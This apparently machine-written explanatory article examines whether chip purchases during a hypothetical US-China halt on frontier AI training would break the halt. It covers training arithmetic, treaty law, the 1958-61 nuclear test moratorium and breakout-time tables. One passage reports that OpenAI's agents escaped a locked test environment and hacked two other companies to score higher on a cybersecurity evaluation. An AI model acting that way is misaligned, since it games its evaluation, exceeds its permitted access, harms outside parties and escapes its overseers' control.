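# Chip purchases and stockpiling by a rival during a halt on frontier AI training

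## AI chips, training halts and where things stand in late 2026

A training halt is an agreement or mutual pledge not to train artificial intelligence (AI) models above a stated size or capability. Discussion of such a halt centres on the United States and China, whose companies build the most capable models. Training these models takes very large numbers of specialised processors, known as AI chips, which both countries also want for many other purposes. One side could therefore keep stockpiling the chips that a forbidden model would need while a halt was in force. Such buying might break the halt, or it might be preparation that the halt permits. Neither government has had to decide which, because no training halt is in force as of early December 2026.

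### What an AI chip does

The models behind today's chatbots and software agents are very long lists of numbers, called parameters, and running a model is mostly multiplying large tables of these numbers. An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for that arithmetic, such as Nvidia's H100 or the chips in Huawei's Ascend series. An H100 can perform about a thousand trillion (10^15) operations a second at the number precision common in training. Each operation is called a FLOP, and the size of a training run is measured by its total FLOP.

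Training is the process that sets the parameters. The developer feeds the model text in small pieces (tokens), compares its predictions with the text that actually follows, and adjusts every parameter slightly to shrink the error. A common rule of thumb puts the cost at six FLOP per parameter per token: two for the prediction and about four for working out the adjustments. For a model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of text, that gives

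6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 10^26 FLOP.

Chips in a large cluster rarely reach their peak speed. At 40% of peak, a single H100 would need about 8,000 years to complete this run, 10,000 would need more than nine months, and 100,000 would need about a month.

Memory is the other reason for using many chips at once. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a trillion parameters at two bytes each fill 25 of them. Training also needs room for the adjustments to the parameters and for running averages of past adjustments, which in a common set-up brings the total to about 16 bytes per parameter, or 200 chips for one copy of the model. Developers then run many copies side by side on different text. The copies have to pool their adjustments at the end of each step before the next can start, so one slow chip or cable delays all the rest. A frontier training cluster therefore needs very fast links between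 its chips. It also needs a lot of power, well over 100 megawatts for a hundred thousand H100s with their servers and cooling.

Running a trained model is called inference. It involves the same multiplications as training but doesn't adjust the parameters, so it takes about two FLOP per parameter per token. Copies serving different users don't need to exchange data, so a company can spread inference over many smaller sites, or run it on the cluster that trained the model. By the same arithmetic, the hundred thousand H100s above could produce up to 20 million tokens a second (in practice fewer, since reading parameters out of memory usually takes longer than multiplying them). A buyer who wants chips for a chatbot business may well place the same order as one planning a frontier training run.

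Training also involves inference. Developers now improve models by having them attempt a task many times and reinforcing the attempts that succeed, and producing those attempts is inference.

### Counting unlike chips

Countries and companies own chips of many makes and generations, so a simple count of chips is close to useless. Analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. They divide each type of chip's peak speed by that of the H100, multiply by the number of those chips, and add up the results. Huawei's Ascend 910C counts as roughly 0.8 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's newer B200 as a little over 2. A company with 50,000 910Cs and 10,000 B200s has somewhat more than 60,000 H100-equivalents.

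H100-equivalents measure arithmetic speed and ignore most other things that matter. Nvidia's H200 counts as one because it has the same peak speed as the H100, even though it has much more memory. The H20, which Nvidia slowed down to meet American export rules for China, counts as only about 0.15. But it has more memory than an H100 and reads it faster, so its count greatly understates how good it is at inference. The unit also leaves out software and the links between chips. It is a fair first measure of how large a training run a side could attempt, but a poorer measure of how well the run would go.

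### What a halt would forbid

Under a training halt, each side would give up training runs above some size limit, which would be hard to set. Companies could still serve their existing models and train smaller ones.

A limit in FLOP is easy to state, and a developer knows before starting whether a planned run will cross it. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, already uses 10^26 FLOP to define which models it covers. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a fixed limit allows stronger models every year. A limit on capability, such as skill at cyberattacks, would avoid this problem, but nobody can measure what a model can do until much of its training has happened.

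No standard exists even for slowing AI development, a milder aim than halting it. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), a discussion for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, covers several possible standards, including capability thresholds, the allocation of computing power, and the division of resources between serving current models and building new ones. Leicht had seen little substantive response from the rest of the industry to the only detailed proposal.

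A halt could be a treaty or a reciprocal pledge. In a treaty, the two sides negotiate one text, which normally defines its terms and sets out how each side may check on the other and how a party can leave. In a reciprocal pledge, each government declares in its own words that it will stop if the other does, and the only penalty for breaking the pledge is that the other side starts again too. The nuclear powers have used both. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 on the basis of separate declarations, and the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 had an agreed text, which required three months' notice for withdrawal.

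For AI, a pledge would be much quicker to make than a treaty, which in the United States needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, but it would also be more fragile. As with the companies in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), each side gains by carrying on whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. A pledge can still hold if each side can quickly see that the other has cheated, but Singer calls the science of verification "nascent" and thinks it is unclear what is technically possible. A pledge also has no common text, so each side judges the other's conduct by its own reading of what the other promised.

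### The calls of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios reported that OpenAI paused its model training because of the incident, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, later spoke of perhaps having to "pace the rate of AI development".

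On 28 July, a week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives had signed it. A few days later, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) counted 1,324 names, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. By mid-September there were nearly 1,400.

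The signatories' request was narrower than the headlines suggested. They asked Washington to support international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI development, meaning the use of AI systems to do AI research. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Zvi Mowshowitz strongly endorses the letter and reads it as a request to prepare mechanisms for later, not to change the pace now. That reading fits the wording, so someone could sign the letter and still oppose a halt.

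*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay from September, gives two reasons for slowing down: AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and a more capable swarm of agents as badly aligned as OpenAI's could do catastrophic damage. Amodei proposes three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The essay adds that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The aim is to leave enough time to make each model safe and for outsiders to confirm that it is.

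Amodei (2026) is blunter in the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, and calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible, adding that Anthropic would stop if it came to think safe development was impossible. The essay proposes legislation with risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that builds AI, and pacing of the frontier. On China, Amodei proposes coordinating on safety while "holding the line on export controls", which means continuing to restrict the chips that China can buy.

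In a 6 December post on X, quoted in International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026), Amodei wrote that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause unilaterally, but that he would support a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China". He put the chances of such a pause at "very low", and the chances of keeping it in place for long lower still, but added that "we should try". According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), a Reuters report, Amodei believes that a global pause could give researchers at least an extra year or two to work on safety.

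The post is more consistent with the November essay than it first appears. A verifiable pause that bound China would remove the fear that an authoritarian state builds AI first. Amodei's other two reasons would still apply, so the post concedes something, but only for a case Amodei doesn't expect.

Amodei does expect a "global slowdown" with several causes. In his scenario, democracies regulate their own companies. Export controls on chips, better security at the laboratories and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) hold China back enough for democracies to accept the delay. China also slows itself somewhat, because AI threatens the Communist Party's hold on politics, and the two sides negotiate restraint on a few matters. This slowdown depends heavily on limiting China's chips, which does not require China's consent. A mutual halt would require it,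 and Amodei's two conditions for a halt, that it be global and verifiable, leave open whether China could keep buying chips during it.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

During President Donald Trump's visit to China in May 2026, he and President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), an official Chinese account.

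Neither government welcomed the September calls for pacing. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call as "fearmongering". Singer attributes this response partly to Chinese opposition to being contained by the United States, and thinks it could change if Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models. On the day of a summit with Xi in Washington, Trump wrote on social media that AI should stay "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took as a sign of continued opposition to guardrails. At the summit, Xi spoke of keeping AI "always under human control". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the two leaders agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents but made no major breakthroughs.

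The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi repeated the phrase about human control and asked for closer coordination on safety risks. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The most definite result came the next day, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military decision made with AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) noted that the Chinese foreign ministry's account described no specific safety mechanism.

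Beijing responded more mildly to Amodei's December post than it had to the September essay. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called for "genuine multilateralism" and a global governance framework based on broad consensus (The News International, *Anthropic CEO's global AI pause proposal draws response from China*, 2026). She neither accepted nor rejected a pause. Trump has rejected one, arguing that restrictions would give China an edge. The US and Chinese presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

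The two governments have a dialogue, an incident channel and an oral understanding about military decisions. None of these limits model training, and neither president has publicly offered a halt.

### What a training pledge leaves open

The United States and China have so far discussed chips as a matter of trade and export licences. In the interview about the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent also said that Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. Speaking days after a new US rule on remote access to chips abroad, he said that Washington had curtailed China's access (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The United States alone imposes these restrictions and can loosen or tighten them. China has promised nothing in return, and the restrictions do not limit how many chips American companies may own.

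Suppose Trump and Xi each announced that their country would train no model above 10^26 FLOP as long as the other did the same. The next day, a Chinese company orders chips worth 100,000 H100-equivalents and says they are for inference. This may be true, since inference uses the same chips, and the order doesn't break the pledge, which covers only training. But once the company has installed and linked the chips, it could exceed the limit with about a month of training. An American company that kept building data centres during the halt would be in the same position, and Chinese officials could raise the same questions about it that American officials raised about the Chinese order.

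## When acquiring chips breaks a halt and when it is permitted preparation

People would argue over how to classify the Chinese company's order for 100,000 H100-equivalents. American officials might call it a breach, a preparation, a hedge or a circumvention, and the right response depends on which it is.

A breach is conduct that the terms of the halt forbid, such as a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP when the limit is 10^26. Filing a required report a week late is also a breach, but no government would restart frontier training over it. Defection is a breach serious enough to release the other side from its own duty to hold back.

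Preparation is any conduct the terms allow that leaves a side better placed when the halt ends. Hedging is preparation by a side that wants the halt to last but is protecting itself in case the other side defects. A government that hoped the halt would collapse could order the same chips, so nobody can identify a hedge from the chips alone.

Circumvention means reaching a forbidden result by a route the terms don't cover. A company might split a large training run into several runs that each stay under the limit and then combine the resulting models, or have a subsidiary do the training in a country that hasn't agreed to the halt. While the Senate was considering the Partial Test Ban Treaty, President Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views*, promised to act if anyone used Cuba, which then hosted Soviet troops, "to circumvent or nullify" the treaty.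 Buying chips is not circumvention in this sense, because it doesn't give the buyer a forbidden model.

### The argument that buying is permitted

The argument for allowing chip purchases is that a halt restricts only what its terms explicitly cover, which is training, and that chips have uses the halt permits. On this view, a side may buy as many chips as it likes, as long as it trains nothing over the limit.

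Governments tend to read arms agreements this way. The treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, and Kennedy assured the senators in the same letter that the United States would carry these on "vigorously and diligently". Negotiators who want to forbid more than the final act can say so in the text, as they did in the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which bans stockpiling and military preparations as well as use. If the United States and China spent a year negotiating a halt and the text didn't mention chips, the omission would look deliberate. It would mean much less if two presidents had simply announced pledges within days of an alarming incident, when perhaps nobody had thought about chips.

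A halt can cover more than training, though. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft an agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. Their draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval for those above 10^22. It also requires the parties to locate existing chips, track new ones and monitor what all of them do, and it allows no more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored sites. A building containing 17 unmonitored H100s would be a breach even if the chips were never switched on. But the draft lets existing AI services continue, and its chip rules concern where chips are and what they run more than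 how many a country owns, so a declared purchase for a monitored data centre seems to be allowed.

The claim about allowed uses is true, but those uses account for only a limited number of chips. At full capacity, a hundred thousand H100s could produce about 1.7 trillion tokens a day from a trillion-parameter model. That is 1,200 tokens, or two or three pages of text, for each person in China, and a country that relies on AI for office work and programming could easily want more. A buyer who gave the same reason for ordering three million H100-equivalents would be claiming a need for about 37,000 tokens per person per day. Even that claim might be honest, since one software agent can use millions of tokens in an afternoon. Allowed use justifies as many chips as the buyer can show a need for, but the two sides will struggle to agree on that number while demand is growing this fast.

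### The argument that buying is defection

The opposing argument is that a side has already begun to defect if it keeps buying more chips than it needs for allowed uses. A halt exists to keep either side from gaining a decisive lead. Extra chips weaken that protection because they shorten their owner's breakout time, the time it would take to finish a forbidden model. The other side can't see what the chips are for, so it has to assume they are for such a model. On this view, it would be too late to respond once the forbidden training run had begun.

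Some halts would have a different purpose. Scher and colleagues want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until somebody can do it safely. They list the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan, so preserving a balance between the two countries can't be its main aim. Amodei also hopes that a global pause would allow more time for safety research. If safety is the purpose, a growing chip stock still matters because it makes a sudden, dangerous training run easier, but American purchases are then as much of a problem as Chinese ones.

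Extra chips also don't always upset the balance between two sides. If one side has one million H100-equivalents and the other has five million, the smaller side gains no decisive lead by buying another 100,000. If both sides' stocks grow by a fifth each year, the ratio between them stays the same, although each side could finish a forbidden model sooner than before.

A rival can't see the buyer's intentions, but it may be able to check how the chips are used. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes inspectors who would work on site alongside data-centre staff, question employees and examine the hardware. A rival that doesn't know what a data centre is doing has good grounds for asking to look inside. If the buyer refuses, that is much stronger evidence of bad intent than the purchase was.

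The argument may also cover too much. Power stations and trained engineers shorten the path to a forbidden model as well, and their purpose is at least as hard to see. If buying chips is defection, then building a power plant in Inner Mongolia or training more computer scientists in Texas may be defection too. A defender can reply that chips are far more specialised, because a power station also serves homes and steelworks and an engineer can change jobs, while AI chips do little except train and run AI models. This is a decent reason to draw the line at chips and not at electricity.

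If owning more chips than permitted uses require counted as breaking a halt, the United States would be in breach from the first day. American companies would already own far more computing power than Chinese companies, and they could turn much of it to forbidden training within weeks.

To be consistent, the defender has to count both sides' entire stocks, not only the chips added during the halt. A cluster that can finish a forbidden model in a month is equally dangerous whether its owner bought it before the halt or during it. Counting only additions would also lock in the leader's advantage, and the follower is unlikely to have agreed to a halt for that purpose. The defender's argument is then a good reason to negotiate a limit on holdings, but it doesn't show that a pledge about training already contains one.

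### What treaty law adds

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) contains most of the international rules for disputes like this. China is a party to it. The United States signed but never ratified it, though it accepts many of its rules as customary law.

Under Article 31, a treaty's terms have their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. "Training" doesn't ordinarily mean buying hardware. The treaty's purpose can help settle what an unclear word covers, such as whether "training" includes further work on an old model, but using it to add a ban on purchases would be hard to justify. If the text remains ambiguous, Article 32 allows interpreters to consult the negotiating records. Those records would weaken the case that buying chips was defection if they showed that one side had proposed a chip limit and the other had refused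 it.

Article 26 requires the parties to perform a treaty in good faith. A government that had prepared everything for a forbidden training run except the final command would have trouble claiming good faith. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had undermined the purpose of a friendship treaty with Nicaragua by attacking Nicaraguan territory and imposing a trade embargo. Ordinary chip purchases are much less serious than those acts.

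Under Article 60, a material breach of a two-party treaty entitles the other party to end or suspend it. A material breach is either a repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose". If the treaty has no provision on chips, buying them is not a material breach, however large or threatening the purchase. But if the treaty requires each side to report its chips and one side hides a warehouse full of them, that side has violated a provision, and the other can argue that the provision was essential.

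Article 65 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires a wronged party to notify the other side before leaving a treaty and to wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. The wronged party would certainly plead urgency, because 100,000 H100s could reach 10^26 FLOP in about a month. Under Article 45, it can lose its right to complain if it knew the facts and carried on as though the treaty still held. The United States licenses the sale of Nvidia's H200 to China, and if it went on issuing licences during a halt, it could hardly treat the deliveries as a breach. It also couldn't easily invoke Article 62, on fundamental changes of circumstances, because that article covers only changes the parties didn't foresee, and the accumulation of chips is foreseeable.

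Between signature and entry into force, Article 18 requires a government to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A buying rush is most likely in this period, since the Senate might take many months to vote. But a larger chip stock on one side would make the coming halt less stable, not pointless. Training the forbidden model before the treaty took effect would come much closer to defeating that purpose.

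The convention on treaties only partly covers informal pledges, because Article 2 limits it to agreements between states that are written and governed by international law. An exchange of letters between Trump and Xi could qualify, since the label and the number of documents don't matter, but two televised speeches would not. Article 3 leaves open whether other kinds of agreement bind the states involved. Public statements are sometimes binding. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself by announcing an end to its atmospheric nuclear tests. The court added that statements limiting a state's freedom should be read restrictively, which favours the view that buying chips is permitted. In practice, no court would rule in time, so each government would decide for itself whether the other had kept its word.

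### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

The nuclear powers had to make that judgement when they suspended testing in 1958. In August, President Dwight Eisenhower offered to stop American tests for a year from the opening of talks on 31 October, unless the Soviet Union resumed its own. Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev agreed to the date but not to a moratorium, according to *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985), an official American history by a physicist who had helped to run the tests. Soviet testing continued into November, as Eisenhower complained in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), and then stopped as well.

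Ogle lists three different pledges that the governments made on successive days in August 1959. The United States would not test before the end of the year, Britain would not test as long as the talks looked promising, and the Soviet Union would not test unless the Western powers did so first. In December, Eisenhower (1959) announced in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* that the American pledge would lapse at the end of the month. He promised only to announce any resumption in advance, and added that weapons research and laboratory experiments would continue.

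Both sides prepared to test again. The American budget for the year from mid-1959 included about $4 million for tunnelling in Nevada, enough to pay some 150 miners, so that full-scale underground tests could start quickly. Alfred Starbird, the general in charge of military applications at the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted planning for tests at sea kept quiet, in case people misinterpreted it as a move towards testing. Ogle remarks that it is hard to see how that could have been a misinterpretation. When the Los Alamos weapons laboratory sent unclassified messages about the planning, Washington promptly told it to classify everything. Yet the United States also reduced much of its existing capacity to test. In August 1959 it put its Pacific test site at Eniwetok on standby, so that resuming tests there would need up to 12 months' notice.

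Soviet preparations went further. The United States Intelligence Board's *Brief of Special National Intelligence Estimate* (1961), from the first week of the new Soviet tests, dated the decision to resume testing "probably in late July". It added that "contingent" preparations at the test sites had been under way for many months by then. The American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience* also places the decision in July. Khrushchev announced it that month at a Kremlin meeting, where only the weapons physicist Andrei Sakharov openly objected. The Soviet Union made the decision public on 31 August and exploded the first bomb the next day. Another 44 followed in about two months. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the United States resumed testing two weeks after the first Soviet explosion, but only with small and mostly underground tests. It wasn't ready to test in the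 atmosphere until the following April.

If the intelligence estimate was right, Soviet crews spent months preparing sites for tests that their leaders had not yet decided to hold. The Americans were doing much the same in their Nevada tunnels, on a smaller scale and with less secrecy. An observer of the Soviet work could not have told whether it was a hedge or a plan to defect, because there may not yet have been a plan. Only the explosion on 1 September broke the Soviet pledge, and Moscow disputed that even this was a breach. The pledge depended on Western restraint, and France, an American ally that had promised nothing, had tested four bombs in the Sahara. The chief Soviet negotiator had warned in the spring that more French tests might compel his country to resume. Time reported that Moscow cited the French tests among its reasons for resuming.

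Kennedy criticized the secret preparation almost as much as the tests. The White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), the text of his address that March, contains a promise "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". Time's *The Atom Decision to Test* reports that he had already told reporters he would demand inspection against preparations for tests as well as against the tests. In the March address he also rejected the alternative of keeping America's own preparations in constant readiness. He argued that top scientists would not stay focused on an experiment that might never take place, and that large laboratories could not stay on standby waiting for another country to cheat. His administration had studied the idea and found it "impossible of execution".

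Eighteen months later, in a September 1963 letter to the Senate leaders, Kennedy promised that the United States would "maintain a posture of readiness to resume testing" in the environments that the new treaty closed. The letter was public, and Moscow let the treaty enter into force a month later. One change was that the treaty allowed underground tests, which gave the laboratories real work to do. Secrecy also mattered less, because an atmospheric test is very hard to hide. In a message to the Senate, Kennedy argued that no country could be certain of violating the treaty undetected. The Soviet Union could tolerate American readiness partly because it would know at once if the Americans acted on it.

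With AI chips, a side can stay ready more cheaply and cheat less visibly than it could with nuclear test sites, so its rival has more reason to worry about preparations than either government had in 1963. Readiness to test nuclear weapons decayed even while the laboratories kept working. In a foreword to Ogle's history, the former weapons-laboratory director John Foster wrote that underground testing sustained only a small fraction of what atmospheric tests would need. *Ready, Set, Getting to Go* (Steeves, 2020) found it uncertain how quickly the United States could resume even underground tests, although the law still required it to be able to. A cluster that serves chatbot customers stays in working order, keeps its engineers in practice and may well turn a profit. A forbidden training run also produces none of the flash or fallout that reveals an atmospheric test.

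### Four tests for a purchase

The moratorium and the arguments about chips suggest that a purchase is more likely to be permitted preparation if it is declared, in proportion to allowed use, open to monitoring, and reversible by the buyer.

Declaring a purchase means telling the other side the number and type of chips and where they will go, preferably before they arrive. Smuggled chips are by nature undeclared. The contrast between 1961 and 1963 shows why declaration matters, but it isn't easy for a government. According to Ogle, in June 1961 the Atomic Energy Commission was planning as if Kennedy would publicly announce preparations for underground tests, while the Defense Department assumed that he would say nothing.

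Under a proportionality test, a buyer who says its chips are for allowed uses must support that claim with numbers: how many users it expects, how many tokens each will use, and how many chips are needed to produce them. These estimates will be rough and need a generous margin because demand is hard to forecast. A buyer who orders ten times what the stated workload needs must still explain the excess.

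Monitoring addresses the complaint that a country can't see what its rival's chips are for. Inspectors, or devices on the chips, would have to show that a cluster was running existing models and not training a new one. Without these checks, the country would have to trust its rival's declaration.

Reversibility determines whether a purchase has a lasting effect on the balance between the sides. An owner can sell chips, disconnect them, or place them in storage that both sides monitor. If the buyer would have to take one of these steps when a purchase proved excessive, the other side could accept the purchase. A purchase can't be reversed once the buyer has built the chips into a military site that no inspector can reach.

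These tests aren't equally important. America's 1963 readiness policy was declared and easy to reverse, and the treaty survived even though no Soviet inspector ever checked the policy. For chips, declaration and monitoring probably matter most, because without them nobody can judge whether the other two tests are met. A secret order for 20,000 H100-equivalents is more worrying than an open order for 100,000, because the side that discovers it can't know whether there are others. If an open order looks too large, the other side can question it, match it or bargain over it.

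If a pledge mentions only training, a chip purchase that fails the tests doesn't breach it. The failure is a sign that the buyer may be getting ready to defect, and a reasonable first response is to demand an explanation and perhaps to prepare in turn. If negotiators write the tests into a treaty, however, hiding chips or turning inspectors away becomes a breach, so each side has something definite to object to long before any forbidden training begins.

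### Hard cases

If a side enters a halt with one million H100-equivalents and another 500,000 on order, its stock will grow by half without any new purchases. Under Article 28 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty doesn't normally bind a party in relation to acts that took place before it came into force. That protects the placing of the order, but not the later delivery or the continuing ownership of the chips. A pledge that covers only training wouldn't restrict the deliveries in any case. Each side should declare its outstanding orders on the first day and treat the deliveries like any other purchase. An automatic exemption for old orders would be a mistake, because companies would rush to order as soon as talks looked serious. If the negotiators want an exemption, the cut-off should be a date before the talks became public.

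Chips left in crates look disproportionate, since they serve no users, but there can be innocent reasons. The data centre may still be waiting for electricity, or a Chinese company may have bought early because it feared tighter American export controls. Crated chips can't train anything until somebody installs, powers and links them, which takes time. They are also easy to count and seal, and while they remain new the owner can sell them for a good price. Declared crates under a seal that both sides check are therefore safer than the same chips running in a data centre. Hidden crates are about the worst case. They draw no power and give off no heat, so electricity records and satellite images won't reveal them, and the owner can't claim they are doing allowed work.

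A halt that forbade replacing worn-out chips would slowly close down the services it meant to allow. But the replacement is usually a better chip. Suppose one chip in twenty fails each year in a stock of a million H100s, and the owner replaces each with a B200, which counts as a little over two H100-equivalents. The number of chips stays the same, but the stock grows by roughly 60,000 H100-equivalents a year. The two sides would therefore have to count replacements by computing power, not by number of chips. The owner should also have to hand over or destroy the old chips in front of a witness, because it could otherwise report working chips as worn out and keep using them.

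Inference-only chips are the easiest to allow, but only up to a point. Nvidia's slowed-down H20 is close to inference-only, and 100,000 of them amount to only about 15,000 H100-equivalents. Even if they worked together as efficiently as H100s, they would need more than six months to reach 10^26 FLOP, compared with about one month for the same number of H100s. But a chip described as "inference-only" can still contribute to training, and H20s could produce the practice attempts from which models now learn. A company that moves its chatbot onto new H20s also frees the H100s that used to run it, so even a purchase used exactly as declared can leave the buyer with a large idle cluster that can train a forbidden model. The proportion test therefore has to cover everything a side owns, including the chips that a new order frees up.

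## Breakout time: how fast a chip stock could be turned to forbidden training

A side's breakout time is how long it would take to finish a forbidden model after deciding to break the halt. The size of a chip stock matters during a halt mainly because it affects this time. If breakout takes a year, the other side can probably notice the violation, protest and respond before the model exists, but if it takes two weeks, the finished model may be the first evidence anyone sees.

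### The formula

The training run itself lasts as long as its arithmetic takes:

time = total FLOP / (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve over the whole run. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second, so at 50% utilisation 100,000 of them perform 5 × 10^19 FLOP per second. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP then takes 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. The same sum for other runs and stocks gives these times:

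| Size of run (FLOP) | 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s | 1,000,000 H100s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 | 23 days | 5.6 hours | 33 minutes |
| 10^26 | 6.3 years | 23 days | 2.3 days |
| 5 × 10^26 | 32 years | 116 days | 12 days |
| 10^27 | 63 years | 231 days | 23 days |

Training time is inversely proportional to the number of chips, so the same purchase saves a small holder far more time than a large one. Another 100,000 H100s would shorten the 5 × 10^26 FLOP run by 58 days for a side that already had 100,000, but by little more than a day for a side that had 900,000.

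### The largest runs of 2026

Developers rarely publish the size of their training runs. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates them, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Models released in 2026 have very probably passed it. *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)* (Parekh, 2026) repeats a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes a guess by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt of about the same for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (Nesov) put the largest models of the year at 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

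A training run of 10^27 FLOP would take 231 days on 100,000 H100s and 23 days on a million. The largest data centre known to Epoch AI, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, so it could finish such a run in about 33 days. It could finish smaller runs much faster. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest data centre of the time could complete more than 20 runs of that size in a month, and expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 a month by the end of 2027.

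Without a halt, developers use additional chips for bigger runs, so frontier training doesn't get any quicker. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. During a halt, the size of a frontier run stays fixed, so every chip a side adds shortens the time it would need to complete one.

Utilisation of 50% is optimistic. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15 to 35% for the main phase of training when estimating the training costs of two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. The companies mostly used H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links. At those rates, 100,000 chips would need between five and thirteen months for the 5 × 10^26 run. The formula also errs in the other direction, because an H100 works about twice as fast at 8-bit precision, which many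 developers now use. A calculation published with *My picture of the present in AI* uses 8-bit precision and 40% utilisation, and gets 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP from 200,000 H100s in three months. The formula is probably accurate to within a factor of about three.

### Work outside the training run

A side that owns chips may still have nowhere to run them. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites build times of about four months for the fastest completed frontier data centre and 12 months for the fastest planned gigawatt site. Finke recommends a withdrawal notice period of only four months, so that members could leave the agreement in time to stay ahead of an outside country that has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build. That works if the outsider has yet to build its data centres, but one that already had a million H100s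 in working data centres could finish a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run more than three months before a member's notice expired.

Dividing the computing a training run needs by the capacity of all the chips in the country would underestimate the breakout time. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the five best-resourced American developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The rest does other work, much of it at sites without fast links to one another. A government that requisitioned it would gain a lot of capacity, but would need time to connect the chips and would have to take them away from paying customers.

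Experiments use more computing than the final run. Denain and Wu found that final runs accounted for about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, 12% of Z.ai's and 23% of MiniMax's. If that spending roughly tracks chip time, a project with a 116-day final run would take about three years in total on the same chips at OpenAI's ratio, and about 17 months at MiniMax's. A side that skipped the experiments could waste the final run. Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model but was not markedly better than smaller rivals, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports a suspicion that it lacked those rivals' improvements in method.

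But most experiments are small enough to stay under a training limit, so a side could run them legally during the halt. It might also copy a method that another developer had already tested. Breakout time starts at the decision to cheat, and a well-prepared side could have finished nearly all its experiments by then.

The rival would also need training data and would have to do post-training, the later stage in which developers turn a raw model into a useful one. Denain and Wu assume much lower utilisation for this stage than for the main phase, because much of the work is inference.

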